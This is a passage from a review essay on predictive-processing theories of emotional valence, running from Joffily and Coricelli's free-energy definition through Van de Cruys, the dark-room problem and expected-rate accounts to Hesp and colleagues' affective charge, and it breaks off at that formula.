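Later work has often reintroduced action. *What is mood?* (2018) cites the 2013 paper among theories on which emotions reflect uncertainty about what one's actions will do to the body. That description fits poorly with an agent that never acts. Joffily himself connected valence with active inference in *The emergence of emotional valence under active inference*, a 2015 talk at a workshop in London. *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* lists the 2013 definition as one of the closest to its own, but restricts valence to systems that would run down unless they acted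 to keep themselves going. In its model of a body, the same forecast error produces a stronger feeling when the energy reserve is low. For the slot-machine agent, which has nothing to lose, an error of a given size means the same at any time.

Joffily and Coricelli also hold that an agent can have a valence without representing it. The agent's model of the slot machine contains the outcome and the machine's tendency to pay, and valence arises as free energy changes while the agent estimates them. They allow that humans may also estimate their own valence, with some uncertainty, as another hidden cause of what they sense.

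The rule uses the change in free energy when λ is above zero, so the program computes that change even though the agent's model leaves it out. When λ is zero, valence has no effect. The paper still marks positive and negative valences on the run with λ at zero, which is consistent with the definition. On this account, then, a system can have valence that doesn't guide learning, choice or attention, the functions Carruthers takes valence to serve.

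Unlike the roboticists, who treated reward as a number, Joffily and Coricelli describe a simulated agent able "to experience basic forms of emotion". But they give no argument that the program feels anything, and their simulation demonstrates a way of adjusting a learning rate.

### Why only the endpoints count

A further consequence follows from the definition by simple addition. In discrete steps, the total valence over a period is

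(F₀ − F₁) + (F₁ − F₂) + … + (Fₙ₋₁ − Fₙ) = F₀ − Fₙ

When valence is summed over discrete time steps, every free energy value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel. Total valence is therefore the free energy at the start minus the free energy at the end, regardless of what happens in between. Integrating −F′ gives the same result in continuous time.

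The driver in the fog had valences of −1, −2, −1, +2 and +1, which add up to −1. A driver whose free energy rose slowly from 1 to 2 and then stayed there, and one whose free energy jumped from 1 to 50 in an accident and then fell back to 2, would each have the same total.

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, found the same cancellation in a theory of reward. They define an animal's drive as how far its body is from an ideal state, and reward as a reduction in drive. They also propose that drive is equivalent to surprise, which makes their reward closely related to −F′. If an animal weights present and future rewards equally, their sum depends only on the states in which its body starts and ends. The animal would then have no reason to prefer a direct recovery from hunger to one that first brought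 it close to starvation.

They conclude that animals have to discount the future, giving less weight to a reward the later it comes. Their illustration is an hour's hill walk between a fixed drop-off and a fixed pick-up point, in which every step down is a reward and every step up a punishment. If all steps count equally, every route has the same total. If earlier steps count for more, the best plan is to go down at once, stay at the bottom for as long as possible and climb back at the end. For a path that ends at the ideal state, they show that

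discounted reward = starting drive − (1 − γ) × discounted sum of drive along the way

where γ is the weight that a reward keeps for each step of delay. When γ is 1, the last term vanishes and the path no longer matters.

Discounting explains how an animal should choose between routes in advance. It is less clear that discounting should change the total of what the animal has felt, since coming late in life does not make a pain milder. Another way to avoid the result is to weigh bad feelings more than good ones, so that a detour through the fog would leave a loss. Carver and Scheier's reference speed would have a similar effect, because subtracting a fixed amount at every step makes a long journey worse than a short one between the same two points. One could also refuse to add feelings up. Ushio and colleagues summarize a whole advertisement by its peak and its final scene, among other measures,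 because people tend to judge an experience by those moments.

If valence is added up over time, there is a limit to how good a life can be. Free energy cannot fall below zero when the outcomes are discrete, like those of the slot machine, so a system that starts at 5 can never accumulate a total above 5, however long it runs. The same holds for a model whose error falls over a training run. Once free energy reaches its minimum, something has to go wrong and raise it before the system can feel good again.

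## 2011 to 2017: feeling from any kind of prediction

Joffily and Coricelli tried out their definition of valence on a slot machine. Sander Van de Cruys, a psychologist at the University of Leuven in Belgium, reached nearly the same definition by considering paintings. In *Putting reward in art*, Van de Cruys and Wagemans (2011) wanted to explain why people enjoy pictures that are hard to make out. The Gestalt psychologists, who studied how vision groups shapes into wholes, had linked beauty with regular, simple and symmetrical forms. Yet many great paintings break up outlines, misplace features or half hide the figure. Tunes that get stuck in people's heads are extremely predictable, but few people call them beautiful.

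### Error as bad in itself

According to the 2011 paper, every prediction error is at least slightly unpleasant. An error means something is wrong with the model an organism relies on, and missing a danger usually does more harm than a false alarm. The first reaction to any mismatch therefore evolved to be unpleasant, even when things turn out better than predicted. A moment later the person reappraises the situation, and a good outcome then feels better than it would have without the unpleasant first reaction. The psychologist George Mandler had held a milder view, that a mismatch produces only arousal, which feels good or bad depending on the circumstances.

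Gustav Klimt's drawing *Reclining Woman* looks at first like a jumble of lines. The viewer has to work to find the silhouette, and according to Van de Cruys and Wagemans, this work makes finding it more pleasurable. A picture can still put viewers off with too much prediction error or bore them with too little. The best amount depends on the viewer's experience, so a picture that baffles a newcomer may be just right for an expert.

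The paper's main thesis, however, is that reducing uncertainty is pleasurable, which is already a claim about change. The claim that error is bad in itself had only indirect support. Van de Cruys and Wagemans noted that surprised faces look much like fearful ones, and that the insula, a brain region involved in disgust and pain, is active when people judge art. But the insula is active in a large share of all brain-imaging studies.

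### From the size of the error to its change

In his 2017 chapter, Van de Cruys equates valence with the change in prediction error, negative when the error grows and positive when it shrinks. He cites the 2011 paper as a source for this view, so he evidently saw his version as a continuation of it, but the two versions assign different valence to some moments.

Suppose a viewer's prediction error jumps to 6 when she first sees the Klimt. It stays at 6 while she can't make sense of the painting, falls to 4 when she recognises an arm, and falls to 1 when she sees the whole figure. If error is bad in itself, being stuck is unpleasant, and recognising the arm is welcome progress, but the remaining error is still unpleasant. If valence is the change in error, only the initial jump is unpleasant, being stuck is neutral, and recognising the arm is purely pleasant.

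One reason for the change of view is Keramati and Gutkin's idea that reward is a reduction in drive, with drive treated as a prediction error. This explains why water is much more rewarding to a thirsty rat than to one that has just drunk.

Another reason is that an animal that predicts far ahead makes many errors that never affect its body, such as a wrong guess about where a sound came from. One such error is weak evidence of how the animal is doing. A steady rise or fall in error is better evidence, because it shows whether the animal is getting worse or better at predicting its surroundings.

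Boredom was also hard to explain on the older view. Habits give little pleasure, though people dislike having them interrupted. If small errors were all that mattered, people would be happiest in a fixed routine. The newer view explains both facts, because a fully learned routine has no error left to reduce and an interruption creates new error.

### Valence without a judge

Van de Cruys identifies valence with the error dynamics themselves, writing that "it is those dynamics" rather than something added to them. On his view, a mind that registers its errors shrinking doesn't also have to judge this to be good. He complains that many psychological theories contain a hidden evaluator, an unexplained inner agent that attaches values to neutral information. Anyone who holds such a theory has to explain how the evaluator knows what is good, which is unnecessary if a shrinking error simply is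 positive valence.

He also calls valence a non-conceptual form of metacognition. Metacognition is the monitoring of one's own mental processes, as when someone senses that a name is on the tip of their tongue. The brain's first-order process uses errors to correct predictions. A second-order process compares those errors over time, which shows how well the predicting is going. On his account, people experience this information as valence. It is non-conceptual because people can use it without concepts, as when a baby senses that a game is getting easier to follow without having the concept of an error.

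It follows that people are often wrong about what pleases them. They credit a painting, for example, when the pleasure comes from their own progress in working out what it shows. A sudden increase in prediction error might underlie both fear and shame, and people tell the two apart by the situation, since shame usually involves what others expect of them. Naming the feeling makes it more predictable and so somewhat less intense.

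Van de Cruys argues that such feelings can occur without an object, citing two patients who felt intense bliss during epileptic seizures that began in the insula. One compared it to an unbroken series of "a-ha" moments. But the same patient described a sense of total certainty, which Van de Cruys interprets as a lack of prediction error. That would mean the error was low rather than falling, so the case fits the view he had abandoned at least as well.

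His two descriptions of valence also require different things of a system. If valence is just the change in error, any system whose errors change has it, even if it keeps no record of them, just as a cup of tea can cool without recording its earlier temperature. This agrees with Joffily and Coricelli, for whom an agent can have a valence that it does not represent. If valence is instead information that comes from comparing errors, the system must keep old errors and compare them with new ones. That would exclude a machine whose errors only its engineers record.

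### Curiosity, jokes and difficult pictures

Van de Cruys applies the idea first to children. Babies want to keep playing peek-a-boo until they can fully predict that the hidden face will return. Toddlers ask for the same bedtime story again and again, and he thinks they enjoy it for as long as they are still learning its plot and sounds. Psychologists had found that people take an interest in things that are new or complex but that they feel able to understand. In his terms, such things produce a prediction error that people expect to be able to reduce. Rats similarly prefer the arms of a maze whose wall patterns are slightly more complex than those they preferred before. This is the same learning progress as in the curious robots, except that for Van de Cruys it is also felt.

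Laughter typically follows a rapid build-up of tension and an equally rapid release. Van de Cruys replaces tension with prediction error. A punchline at first makes no sense, so error rises sharply and the listener expects to make little progress in reducing it. Then a second interpretation makes everything fit, and error falls much faster than expected. The explanation depends on the difference between actual and expected progress, an idea he takes from Carver and Scheier's reference speed.

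Some invented numbers show why he has good reason to bring in expectations. If a joke raises a listener's error from 1 to 6 and then returns it to 1, the changes are worth −5 and +5, which cancel, so the joke leaves the listener no better off than silence would. Suppose instead that only departures from the expected change count, and that once confused, the listener expects error to fall by 1. The actual fall of 5 is then worth +4. A listener who did not know a joke was coming still loses 5 from the confusion and ends at −1. One who did know expected to be confused, loses nothing from it, and ends at +4. By this account, a joke works best on people who expect to be surprised. Van de Cruys and Wagemans had made a similar point about museums, where visitors can enjoy being baffled because they came expecting it.

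Pictures that never resolve are harder to explain. The 2011 paper suggests that a picture's meaning can resolve an error in its style. For example, the broken face in Picasso's *Weeping Woman* makes sense because she is grieving. The paper also suggests that viewers might mistake the arousal caused by the errors for liking. Hyper-realistic painting is the hardest case because it leaves a viewer little to work out, and the paper describes its explanations there as ad hoc.

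Pepperell, an artist who also researches perception, goes further in *Being alive to the world* (2024). He argues that some works fascinate and exhilarate people because viewers' prediction errors multiply and they cannot reduce them. If he is right, error that stays high or grows can feel good, which neither version of the theory allows. The best reply is probably that such pictures keep offering small discoveries, which the 2011 paper calls "micro-rewards". Deciding between these explanations would require tracking a viewer's errors from moment to moment, and Van de Cruys acknowledges that it is hard to find out which predictions people are making.

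### The dark room

The dark-room problem is the objection that if the brain aims to keep prediction error small, people ought to shut themselves in a dark, silent room, where nothing unexpected happens. Hunger does not obviously solve the problem. Klein pointed out in *What do predictive coders want?* (2018) that a brain in such a room could accurately predict that hunger would keep growing until the person died.

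The usual reply is that surprise depends on the model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) distinguishes two quantities:

H(S), the average surprise of a creature's states taken by themselves

H(S | m), their average surprise given the creature's own model m

A dark room makes the first small, but the second is large for any animal whose model predicts food, light and company. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* says a bat, though, might feel at home there.

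Van de Cruys accepts this reply but thinks it explains only why people would not stay in the room, not why they look for surprises. He adds that people make abstract predictions about themselves, which they can often confirm only by tolerating smaller errors. For example, someone who expects to be a good darts player has to put up with many bad throws first. A creature that has learned to expect progress will also not be satisfied for long in a place that never changes.

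The dark-room problem is about what people do, but the definition of valence also has consequences for how the room would feel. Once the occupant got used to the room, prediction error would stop changing and valence would be zero. The room would not be blissful, which removes some of the puzzle, but it would not be unpleasant either, so the rate of change alone gives the occupant no reason to leave. Boredom becomes unpleasant if valence instead depends on how the rate compares with what the occupant expects. For example, if they expect error to fall by 2 every hour and it does not fall at all, the shortfall of 2 feels bad.

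In *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), Sun and Firestone objected that replies of this kind explain too much. If people leave dark rooms because they predict they won't linger there, one could equally say that they dance because they predict they won't stand still. Sun and Firestone compared this to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky had answered Skinner that a principle that can account for any behaviour in this way explains none.

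In a follow-up, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone added a drip and a thermostat to the room so that all the body's predictions would come true, but they doubt that anyone would stay even then. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argued in *Curious Inferences* that exploring reduces error in the long run. But Sun and Firestone point out that terminally ill people, who have no long run in which to reduce error, also take the trips they have always dreamed of.

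The idea that people expect a certain rate of progress is less open to the charge of triviality, because it applies to every monotonous place, not just dark rooms, and could turn out to be false. Van de Cruys suggests that people learn what rate to expect from experience, with some influence from their genes. If experience is the main factor, someone who spends years in a dull place should gradually come to expect less progress and stop minding the dullness.

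### Welcome surprises and expected pain

Pleasant surprises are a problem for the view that prediction errors feel bad. Van de Cruys replies that even a welcome surprise may begin with a brief negative reaction, and he cites some evidence from people and monkeys. He adds that what people call surprise lasts longer than a single error and includes what happens to the error afterwards.

This explains how pleasure could follow a shock, but not why it follows only some shocks. A letter about an unexpected inheritance and one about an unexpected debt both cause a jump in error, which shrinks as the reader absorbs the news. The theory can explain the difference only through other predictions, such as being able to pay the rent, which the inheritance supports and the debt undermines. Joffily and Coricelli also relied on other predictions to explain the friend at the door.

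Pain raises the opposite difficulty, since a needle still hurts when the patient knows exactly when it will go in. According to Van de Cruys, the patient predicts the pain at one level, but experience can never make tissue damage expected at every level. The body keeps predicting that it will be intact, so the needle always causes an error at some level.

That would be a good answer if error were bad in itself, but on the 2017 view an error is unpleasant only while it is growing. This covers the needle going in, but an ache that stays equally strong for an hour would have zero valence, although it hurts throughout. A severe pain that was slowly easing would have positive valence, but few people would call the pain pleasant, even though the easing is welcome. In this case, the theory is worse for tying valence to the change in error instead of its size.

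### The lottery ticket

In predictive processing, a reward is a state that an organism expects to be in. The neuroscientists Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw asked what this implies for a woman who has lived all her life in what they call the "statistical bath" of poverty. Everything in her experience makes wealth improbable, so if she wants what she expects, she should turn down a winning lottery ticket.

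Van de Cruys answers that she has more than one prediction. However long she has been poor, she still expects to be well fed and to provide for her family, and she may also have adopted other people's expectations. The ticket contradicts her prediction of poverty but fulfils the others, so she accepts it. He adds that wealth may then cause her many prediction errors, and that most lottery winners like to keep their jobs and live much as before.

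The answer works only if the theory provides a way to tell which of her predictions are wants. Van de Cruys relies mainly on the hierarchy. Predictions about what is likely tend to sit low in it, change quickly and concern what will happen when she sees or does something. Predictions about what she wants, such as the expectation of being a good person, sit higher, are more abstract and change slowly. Wants are also less flexible, and evolution has fixed some of them, such as those about the state of the body. He concedes that the distinction needs more work.

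A prediction's height in the hierarchy does not seem to determine whether it is a desire. The woman's belief that people like her stay poor is abstract, slow to change and confirmed by a lifetime of evidence, so by that standard it should be one of her deepest desires. Nearly everyone is sure that they will die, but few people want to. The desire to scratch an itch is a desire even though it is concrete and fleeting.

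In *Controlled Optimism* (2020), Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark gave up the idea of a fixed order. "There are no fixed hierarchies here," they write, because a hunger striker's political expectations can temporarily outweigh those of the body. In their account, a prediction becomes a goal because of its precision, which depends partly on how confident people are that they can bring about the outcome. In their example, a girl who sees herself as a maths whiz discovers that she is not very good at maths. She revises the prediction, and her goal becomes an ordinary belief.

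Precision explains the lottery case better than height does. Once she has a ticket, the woman might become less confident that she will be poor but stay confident that she will feed her children. But in a counterexample from Sun and Firestone, someone going out for the evening predicts from experience that she will drink too much, so she takes less cash and asks her friends to keep an eye on her. She is confident of the prediction and could easily make it true, yet she tries to make it false. If a confident prediction about one's own behaviour were a goal, making it should lead her to drink more.

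If, deep down, she predicted staying sober with even greater confidence, she would be badly mistaken about her own expectations. Sun and Firestone also object to the word "optimistic", which Van de Cruys and colleagues use for predictions that work as goals. An optimist expects to get what they want, so we can't tell which of a person's predictions are optimistic without knowing what that person wants. An ascetic's optimistic prediction might be a day of solitary meditation.

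The hierarchy explains how someone can expect one thing and want another at the same time, but not which of the two is the want. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, start from the idea that a predictive system gives priority to some of its predictions, but something still has to set the priorities. This problem affects valence as well as motivation, because without a way to pick out wants, the theory cannot explain why the legacy feels good and the debt feels bad.

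### Any processing, or a living body

Van de Cruys traces these priorities ultimately to the body, but he argues that feelings do not have to be about the body. Other theorists, such as Anil Seth and Lisa Feldman Barrett, explain emotion through the brain's predictions about the body's internal condition. He objects that if someone's brain perfectly predicted what the body was about to need, the body could be highly aroused with little emotion. In his view, emotion depends on whether prediction errors are growing or shrinking, and errors about a melody or an argument can also grow or shrink. He therefore holds that "emotions can emerge from any processing, not just that about the body".

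Taken alone, this account implies that a system that only predicts could have valence. A video model's valence would be positive while its prediction errors shrank during training, and negative if its training data suddenly became much harder to predict. It would not need a body or a goal, but whether it felt anything would still depend on whether it was conscious.

But later in the chapter he explains why predictions have any value. Living things have to keep their temperature, blood sugar and so on within certain limits or die. Because they can't do this without dealing with the outside world, they build a model of it. When an organism makes a prediction, something is at stake "because of the link from the quality of predictions to basic organismic functioning".

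Going by that passage alone, a pure predictor would have no valence. A video model does not keep itself in existence by predicting well, and nothing in it starts to break down when it predicts badly. Its developers might delete it for performing poorly, but that would be their decision. Its errors would grow and shrink without this being good or bad for the model.

The passages can be reconciled if having a body to maintain determines which systems have valence, and error dynamics determine what valence they have at a given moment. "Any processing" would then mean any processing in a living thing. Van de Cruys supports this reading when he says that every part of an organism's model is relevant to the organism, because an irrelevant part would not have formed.

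In his discussion of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, Van de Cruys holds that value comes from the organism, which maintains itself well or badly, and not from the process of evolution. When a mammal swallows the bacterium, it responds to the warmth by turning down the genes it uses for breathing oxygen, because it is about to reach the gut, where there is little. Natural selection supplied this prediction, but on his view it is not the source of the value. This counts against an alternative reading, in which the body matters only because evolution produced predictive brains to keep bodies alive, and a brain's errors could have valence without that connection.

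The first reading also has a drawback. If valence is simply the change in error, its definition cannot include a further condition about bodies. With such a condition, the same fall in error could be positive valence in an animal and nothing in a machine, so valence would have to be more than the dynamics of error.

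## 2019 and 2020: from the actual rate of error reduction to the expected rate

On Van de Cruys's definition, errors can fall without anyone noticing, so it is unclear how the fall would enter experience. In *The feeling of grip* (published online in 2017 and in print in 2019), Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld answer that people feel it in their bodies. In 2020, Pablo Fernández Velasco and Slawa Loev argued that people never feel the rate at which error falls, only their own prediction of that rate.

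### Doing better than expected

Active inference favours policies that resolve uncertainty, so a mouse in an unfamiliar maze should look around before committing to a route. Kiverstein and colleagues point out that this doesn't explain why exploring feels good. They propose that new things offer a chance to reduce error quickly, and that people feel good when error falls faster than they expected.

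Someone on crutches with a broken leg gets around far more slowly than they are used to, and finds it frustrating. Someone who finds it easy to chat to a stranger in a second language is pleased, because error is falling faster than they expected. A large error can even be welcome if the person thinks they can resolve it. At a dull concert, the music may be so familiar that the listener has no error left to reduce, or so complex that they can't reduce the error they have. Either way, they make less progress than they expected and want to leave.

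Kiverstein and colleagues credit this comparison with expectation to both Joffily and Coricelli and Van de Cruys, but Joffily and Coricelli's 2013 definition doesn't contain it. The comparison is closer to Carver and Scheier's reference speed, although that was a standard of adequate progress, not a forecast. The two accounts lead to different predictions for a patient whose doctor has warned them to expect six slow weeks on crutches. If feeling depends on expectation, the slowness should stop being frustrating once the patient believes the doctor, because it is no worse than expected. If the patient still regards the pace as inadequate, Carver and Scheier would predict that it will keep feeling bad.

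The feeling also helps people decide how far to trust what they are doing. When error falls more slowly than expected, a person should lose confidence in their current policy and pay more attention to their errors. A beginner who joins a swimming class full of proficient swimmers finds every exercise too hard, feels out of place and looks for another class. Without the feeling, they might persist for weeks. Joffily and Coricelli's rule similarly made their agent rely less on its old beliefs when valence was negative.

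Kiverstein and colleagues apply the theory most boldly to superforecasters, people who predict events such as elections and wars much better than chance. They suggest that these forecasters pay close attention to feelings about how their errors are changing, and use those feelings to adjust their confidence. They present this as a prediction of the theory and offer no evidence about what superforecasters feel.

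They also hold that valence belongs to affordances, the possibilities for action that a situation offers. An apple looks inviting to a hungry person until they bite it and find it rotten. On this view, feeling good or bad is partly a bodily readiness to approach or avoid something, so the account includes action from the start.

### The argument from consciousness

Fernández Velasco and Loev (2024), in *Metacognitive Feelings*, restate the view of felt valence that they had published online in 2020. The original argument has three premises:

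1. Only predictions are contents of conscious experience.
2. Valence is a content of conscious experience.
3. The rate at which error falls is not a prediction.

Therefore, valence is not the rate at which error falls.

If the premises are true, the conclusion follows. The argument also counts against the view that valence is progress compared with expectation. The difference between the expected and actual fall in prediction error is itself a prediction error about other errors, so by the same reasoning it could not be a conscious content either.

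In the 2019 and 2020 accounts, valence depends on the expected rate of error reduction instead of the actual rate. The expected rate is the system's own prediction of how fast its error will fall. A feeling is good if this rate is positive and bad if it is negative, and it is more intense the further the rate is from zero. On these accounts, the actual rate might still be a kind of unconscious valence.

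The theory also explains what feelings are about. A walker who meets a bear predicts that error will rise and infers that the bear is the cause, so the fear is directed at the bear. In a mood such as depression, the brain predicts that things will go badly but finds no particular cause, perhaps because the cause is a chemical change or a long run of small failures. The person then experiences the whole world as lacking opportunities.

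### One fall in error, three valences

Suppose a man is learning Danish from the radio. In one minute, his prediction error falls from 10 to 8. He had expected it to fall by 3, and he expects it to fall by 2.5 in the next minute.

| What valence is | Calculation | Valence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 10 − 8 | +2 | Joffily and Coricelli; Van de Cruys |
| Rate against expectation | 2 − 3 | −1 | Kiverstein and colleagues |
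| Expected rate | forecast for the next minute | +2.5 | Fernández Velasco and Loev |

He should be pleased with his progress, disappointed by it, or encouraged about the next minute, depending on the theory. If the presenter then announces an interview in a difficult dialect, the listener might expect error to rise by 4. His expected rate of error reduction drops to −4, although the minute he has just heard has not changed.

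A system needs only changing errors to have a rate of error reduction, but it can fall short of expectations only if it also has an earlier forecast of its progress. An expected rate requires a forecast but no comparison with the outcome, so a system could have a positive expected rate of error reduction while its errors were growing.

Using the expected rate of error reduction removes the limit on total valence that followed from Joffily and Coricelli's definition. If valence is the actual rate, a listener whose error stays at 8 for an hour has a total valence of zero. If valence is the expected rate and he keeps expecting a fall of 2.5 in the next minute, his total for the hour is +150. The limit returns only if his forecasts are accurate, because the expected falls then add up to the actual ones. Under this theory, someone can therefore feel good by persistently overestimating their own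 progress.

### Whether only predictions are conscious

Fernández Velasco and Loev take the premise that only predictions are conscious from the standard view in predictive processing. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy defended this view as the best explanation of several findings. In binocular rivalry, for example, one eye sees a picture of a face and the other a picture of a house, and people usually see the face and the house by turns, not a blend. Hohwy argues that the brain rejects the blend because a face and a house almost never occupy the same place, and that people see whichever hypothesis the brain currently favors. Expectation also affects bodily feelings, since harmless stimuli tend to hurt when people expect pain.

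These findings support the claim that predictions shape experience, but they are weaker evidence that errors never enter it. Seth and Friston (2016), in *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain*, call predictions the "preferred vehicle" of conscious emotion but treat this as still to be tested. They suggest using brain scans detailed enough to separate signals that carry predictions from signals that carry errors. They wrote that there was then no direct evidence for or against either kind of signal in the brain's sensing of the body's internal state.

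Surprise seems to be a counterexample to this premise, since someone who expects another stair and finds none seems to feel the mismatch itself. Fernández Velasco and Loev regard surprise as a model of how errors are changing, and therefore as a prediction. This is consistent with the premise, but any apparent experience of error could be redescribed in the same way, as a prediction about error. Without an independent test of the kind Seth and Friston propose, it is hard to see what would count against the premise.

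One could also deny that valence is a content of experience. When a short-sighted person takes off their glasses, the street looks blurred, but they need not take the street to have fuzzy edges. The blur is a feature of how they see. Valence might similarly be a feature of how an experience unfolds. The way errors change could then make experience pleasant or unpleasant, even if every content of experience is a prediction. Van de Cruys could give this reply, since he identifies valence with the dynamics of prediction error. It is probably the best way to keep the claim that valence depends on the rate of error reduction while accepting Hohwy's view.

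Even if all the premises are true, they don't establish that valence is a forecast. In predictive processing, a "prediction" is often the brain's best estimate of what is happening now, as when someone sees a red ball in front of them. If conscious contents are predictions in this sense, felt valence could be an estimate of how fast error is falling now. For the man listening to Danish, that estimate might lie between the fall of 3 he expected and the fall of 2 that occurred. If he gave both equal weight, it would be 2.5, the same as his forecast. But the announcement about the dialect would change his forecast to −4 without changing his estimate of the past minute.

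Fernández Velasco and Loev's own examples give mixed support to the idea that valence is a forecast of further progress in reducing error, rather than an estimate of the progress under way. In one example, they ask the reader to make sense of the sentence "The haystack was important because the cloth ripped." It is baffling until one hears the word "parachute", and the sudden understanding is pleasant. By then hardly any error is left to reduce, so if valence were a forecast of further progress, the pleasure should already have gone. An estimate of the progress under way fits this example better.

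In their other example, someone tries to remember the capital of Nepal and has a pleasant feeling of knowing the answer. They say the feeling fades once "Kathmandu" comes to mind, because the person no longer expects any reduction in error. Here valence is a forecast, because an estimate of present progress would make the feeling strongest when the answer arrived. They could reply that the reader of the haystack sentence briefly expects the progress to continue, or that remembering the capital brings a separate feeling of satisfaction. Some feelings may also depend on expected progress and others on progress just made.

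The premise also doesn't specify which predictions are conscious. *From Insentient Allostasis to Adaptive Bodily Selfhood* (2026) raises this problem for theories of the bodily self. The nervous system keeps predicting and regulating the body in dreamless sleep, so such predictions can't be enough for feeling. The paper suggests that conscious regulation may also require adjusting precision in real time and modelling oneself in different possible futures. By the same reasoning, a system that predicts its own rate of error reduction need not feel anything, even if felt valence in people is such a prediction.

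### Getting a rate from precision

Using the expected rate of error reduction seems to require more of a system than using the actual rate, because the system must also predict how quickly its error will fall. Fernández Velasco and Loev argue that a predictive brain needs nothing extra to do this, because it already has to estimate precision. Precision partly determines how quickly error falls, so any system with expectations about precision implicitly has expectations about the rate.

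In the dark, the woman reaching for her cup closed a third of the gap between what she believed and what she saw. With the lamp on, she would have closed two thirds. If she can predict how precise her eyesight will be in each light, she can also predict what share of any such gap she will close.

But to predict the rate, she also needs to know how large her errors will be. If she already knows exactly where the cup is, the lamp makes her eyesight more precise without reducing any error, because there is none to reduce. She also can't predict from precision alone that error is about to rise, because the share of the gap that she closes can't be negative, whatever the precisions. On this theory, all bad feelings consist in expecting error to rise, so the walker who meets a bear needs to forecast new errors as well as judge how reliable their senses are.

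An expected rate that the brain has only "implicitly" may also not be an actual prediction. A driver who knows her speed and the distance left can work out when she will arrive, but may never have done so. If the brain has an expected rate only in this sense, there may be no prediction of the rate to serve as a conscious content, which the argument from consciousness required. Fernández Velasco and Loev allow that some creatures may predict the rate explicitly. That would meet the requirement, but the brain would then have to make an additional prediction.

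### Heartbeats and Chopin

The main rival within predictive processing is interoceptive inference, which holds that emotions come from the brain's predictions about what is causing the signals it receives from inside the body. *Interoceptive inference, emotion, and predictive selfhood* (Seth, 2015) gives the example of falling blood sugar. The signals no longer match what the brain predicts, so it revises its predictions, and the person feels hungry. The body can then burn stored fat, or the person can eat something sweet, and either will reduce the error.

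Seth and Friston extend this to emotion in general. Any representation that generates predictions about the inside of the body has emotional content. For instance, an embarrassed person blushes because their brain predicts a blush and reflexes make the prediction true. *Emotion Beyond Bias* warns against confusing this theory with the view that emotions are prediction errors. In the theory, the brain uses errors as signals to reach a conclusion about the body, and the emotion is that conclusion.

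Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion is closely related. As *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* summarises it, the brain combines context with core affect, which reflects things like heart rate and energy balance. This process serves allostasis, the regulation of the body in advance of its needs. The same work criticises Barrett for not basing the theory on rewards and punishers.

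Fernández Velasco and Loev argue that interoceptive predictions are not enough for affect, because people often notice their heartbeat, breathing or stomach at work without feeling good or bad. People with Cotard syndrome, who believe they are dead, seem to lose their feelings while still sensing their bodies normally.

In *Being a beast machine*, Seth and Tsakiris (2018) emphasize predictions that regulate the body over those that merely describe it. A defender of interoceptive inference could say that only regulatory predictions produce affect, which might explain why idly noticing a heartbeat is neutral. But this narrower theory has trouble with music. The philosopher Jennifer Corns had pointed out that the body keeps many things within limits, but surely not its exposure to Chopin's cello sonata. If listening to the sonata regulates nothing, it is unclear why it should be pleasant.

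The Chopin sonata is less of a problem for Seth and Friston's broader version, because music gives people goosebumps, so hearing it may well generate predictions about the body. But the broader version also implies that every felt heartbeat is emotional. To answer both objections, a defender would need a rule that counts hearing the sonata as emotional without counting every felt heartbeat.

The rule would also have to separate good feelings from bad ones, since a racing heart can accompany terror at a bear or delight on a date. Defining a bad feeling as a prediction that the body is about to leave its safe range would create a problem. Predictions that regulate the body tend to bring about what they predict, so a bad feeling would push the body out of the range it was supposed to protect.

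Fernández Velasco and Loev combine interoceptive inference with their own theory, in which the expected rate supplies the valence and bodily changes serve as cues for predicting that rate. A quickening pulse, for example, might help someone judge how an attempt to remember a name is going. Bodily changes are then evidence about the rate rather than part of valence, and the definition of the expected rate allows a system to predict it from other evidence.

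They explain the pleasure of music by the way composers play with expectations. When a familiar pattern changes, a listener at first expects her error to grow, which feels bad. As she becomes confident that she can follow the new pattern, she expects error to fall, which feels good, until the music changes again. She may also have a longer-term expectation that she is about to grasp how the whole piece fits together. Her expected rate of error reduction might be −1 for the next few notes and +3 for the movement. In their view, this tension between timescales accounts for much of what it is like to listen to music.

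The theory has no rule for combining the two numbers, so it can't be used to tell whether she is enjoying herself on balance. The explanation also works best for music she is still learning, but their example against interoceptive inference is a favourite piece, which the listener has probably heard many times. Once she knows the sonata by heart, she has little left to work out about its structure. Every change of pattern might still surprise her ear, but she could predict each rise in error as accurately as each fall. If error ends at the level where it began, the expected rises and falls cancel, and the sonata should give her as much displeasure as pleasure every time she plays it.

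## 2021 to 2026: valence as confidence in one's own actions

All three formulas for the man learning Danish apply to someone who only listens to the radio. In *Deeply Felt Affect*, Hesp, Smith and colleagues (2021) proposed a formula that applies only to an agent with a decision to make. In their model, valence depends on how much the agent trusts its action model, the part of its generative model that predicts what each policy would lead to. Roughly, the agent feels good when it becomes surer of what to do and bad when it becomes less sure.

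### How the agent arrives at a feeling

Like the woman deciding whether to turn on the lamp, the agent converts the expected free energy of each policy into a probability. Her example left out the policy precision, γ, which multiplies the expected free energies before the conversion. Suppose two policies have expected free energies of 1 and 3, where lower is better. The agent picks the better policy 55 per cent of the time if γ is 0.1, and 98 per cent of the time if γ is 2. So γ represents the agent's confidence in its action model. Hesp and colleagues call the expected value of γ "subjective fitness", the agent's own estimate of how well the model fits.

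Leaving out habits, the model works like this:

1. The agent computes the expected free energy G of every policy. Its initial belief in the policies is π₀ = softmax(−γG).
2. It makes an observation and works out how well each policy accounts for what it has seen. The measure is ordinary free energy, F, computed separately for each policy. The revised belief is π = softmax(−γG − F), so a policy that explains the observations badly loses probability.
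3. It checks whether probability has moved towards the policies with good scores. If it has, the agent raises γ, and if probability has moved the other way, it lowers γ.
4. It treats this adjustment as evidence about a higher-level state, which is either good or bad. Its belief about that state helps to set γ for the next round.

In active inference, believing in a policy is the same as being inclined to follow it, so an observation can change what the agent is inclined to do.

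Affective charge is the quantity that drives the adjustment in step 3:

AC = (π₀ − π) · G

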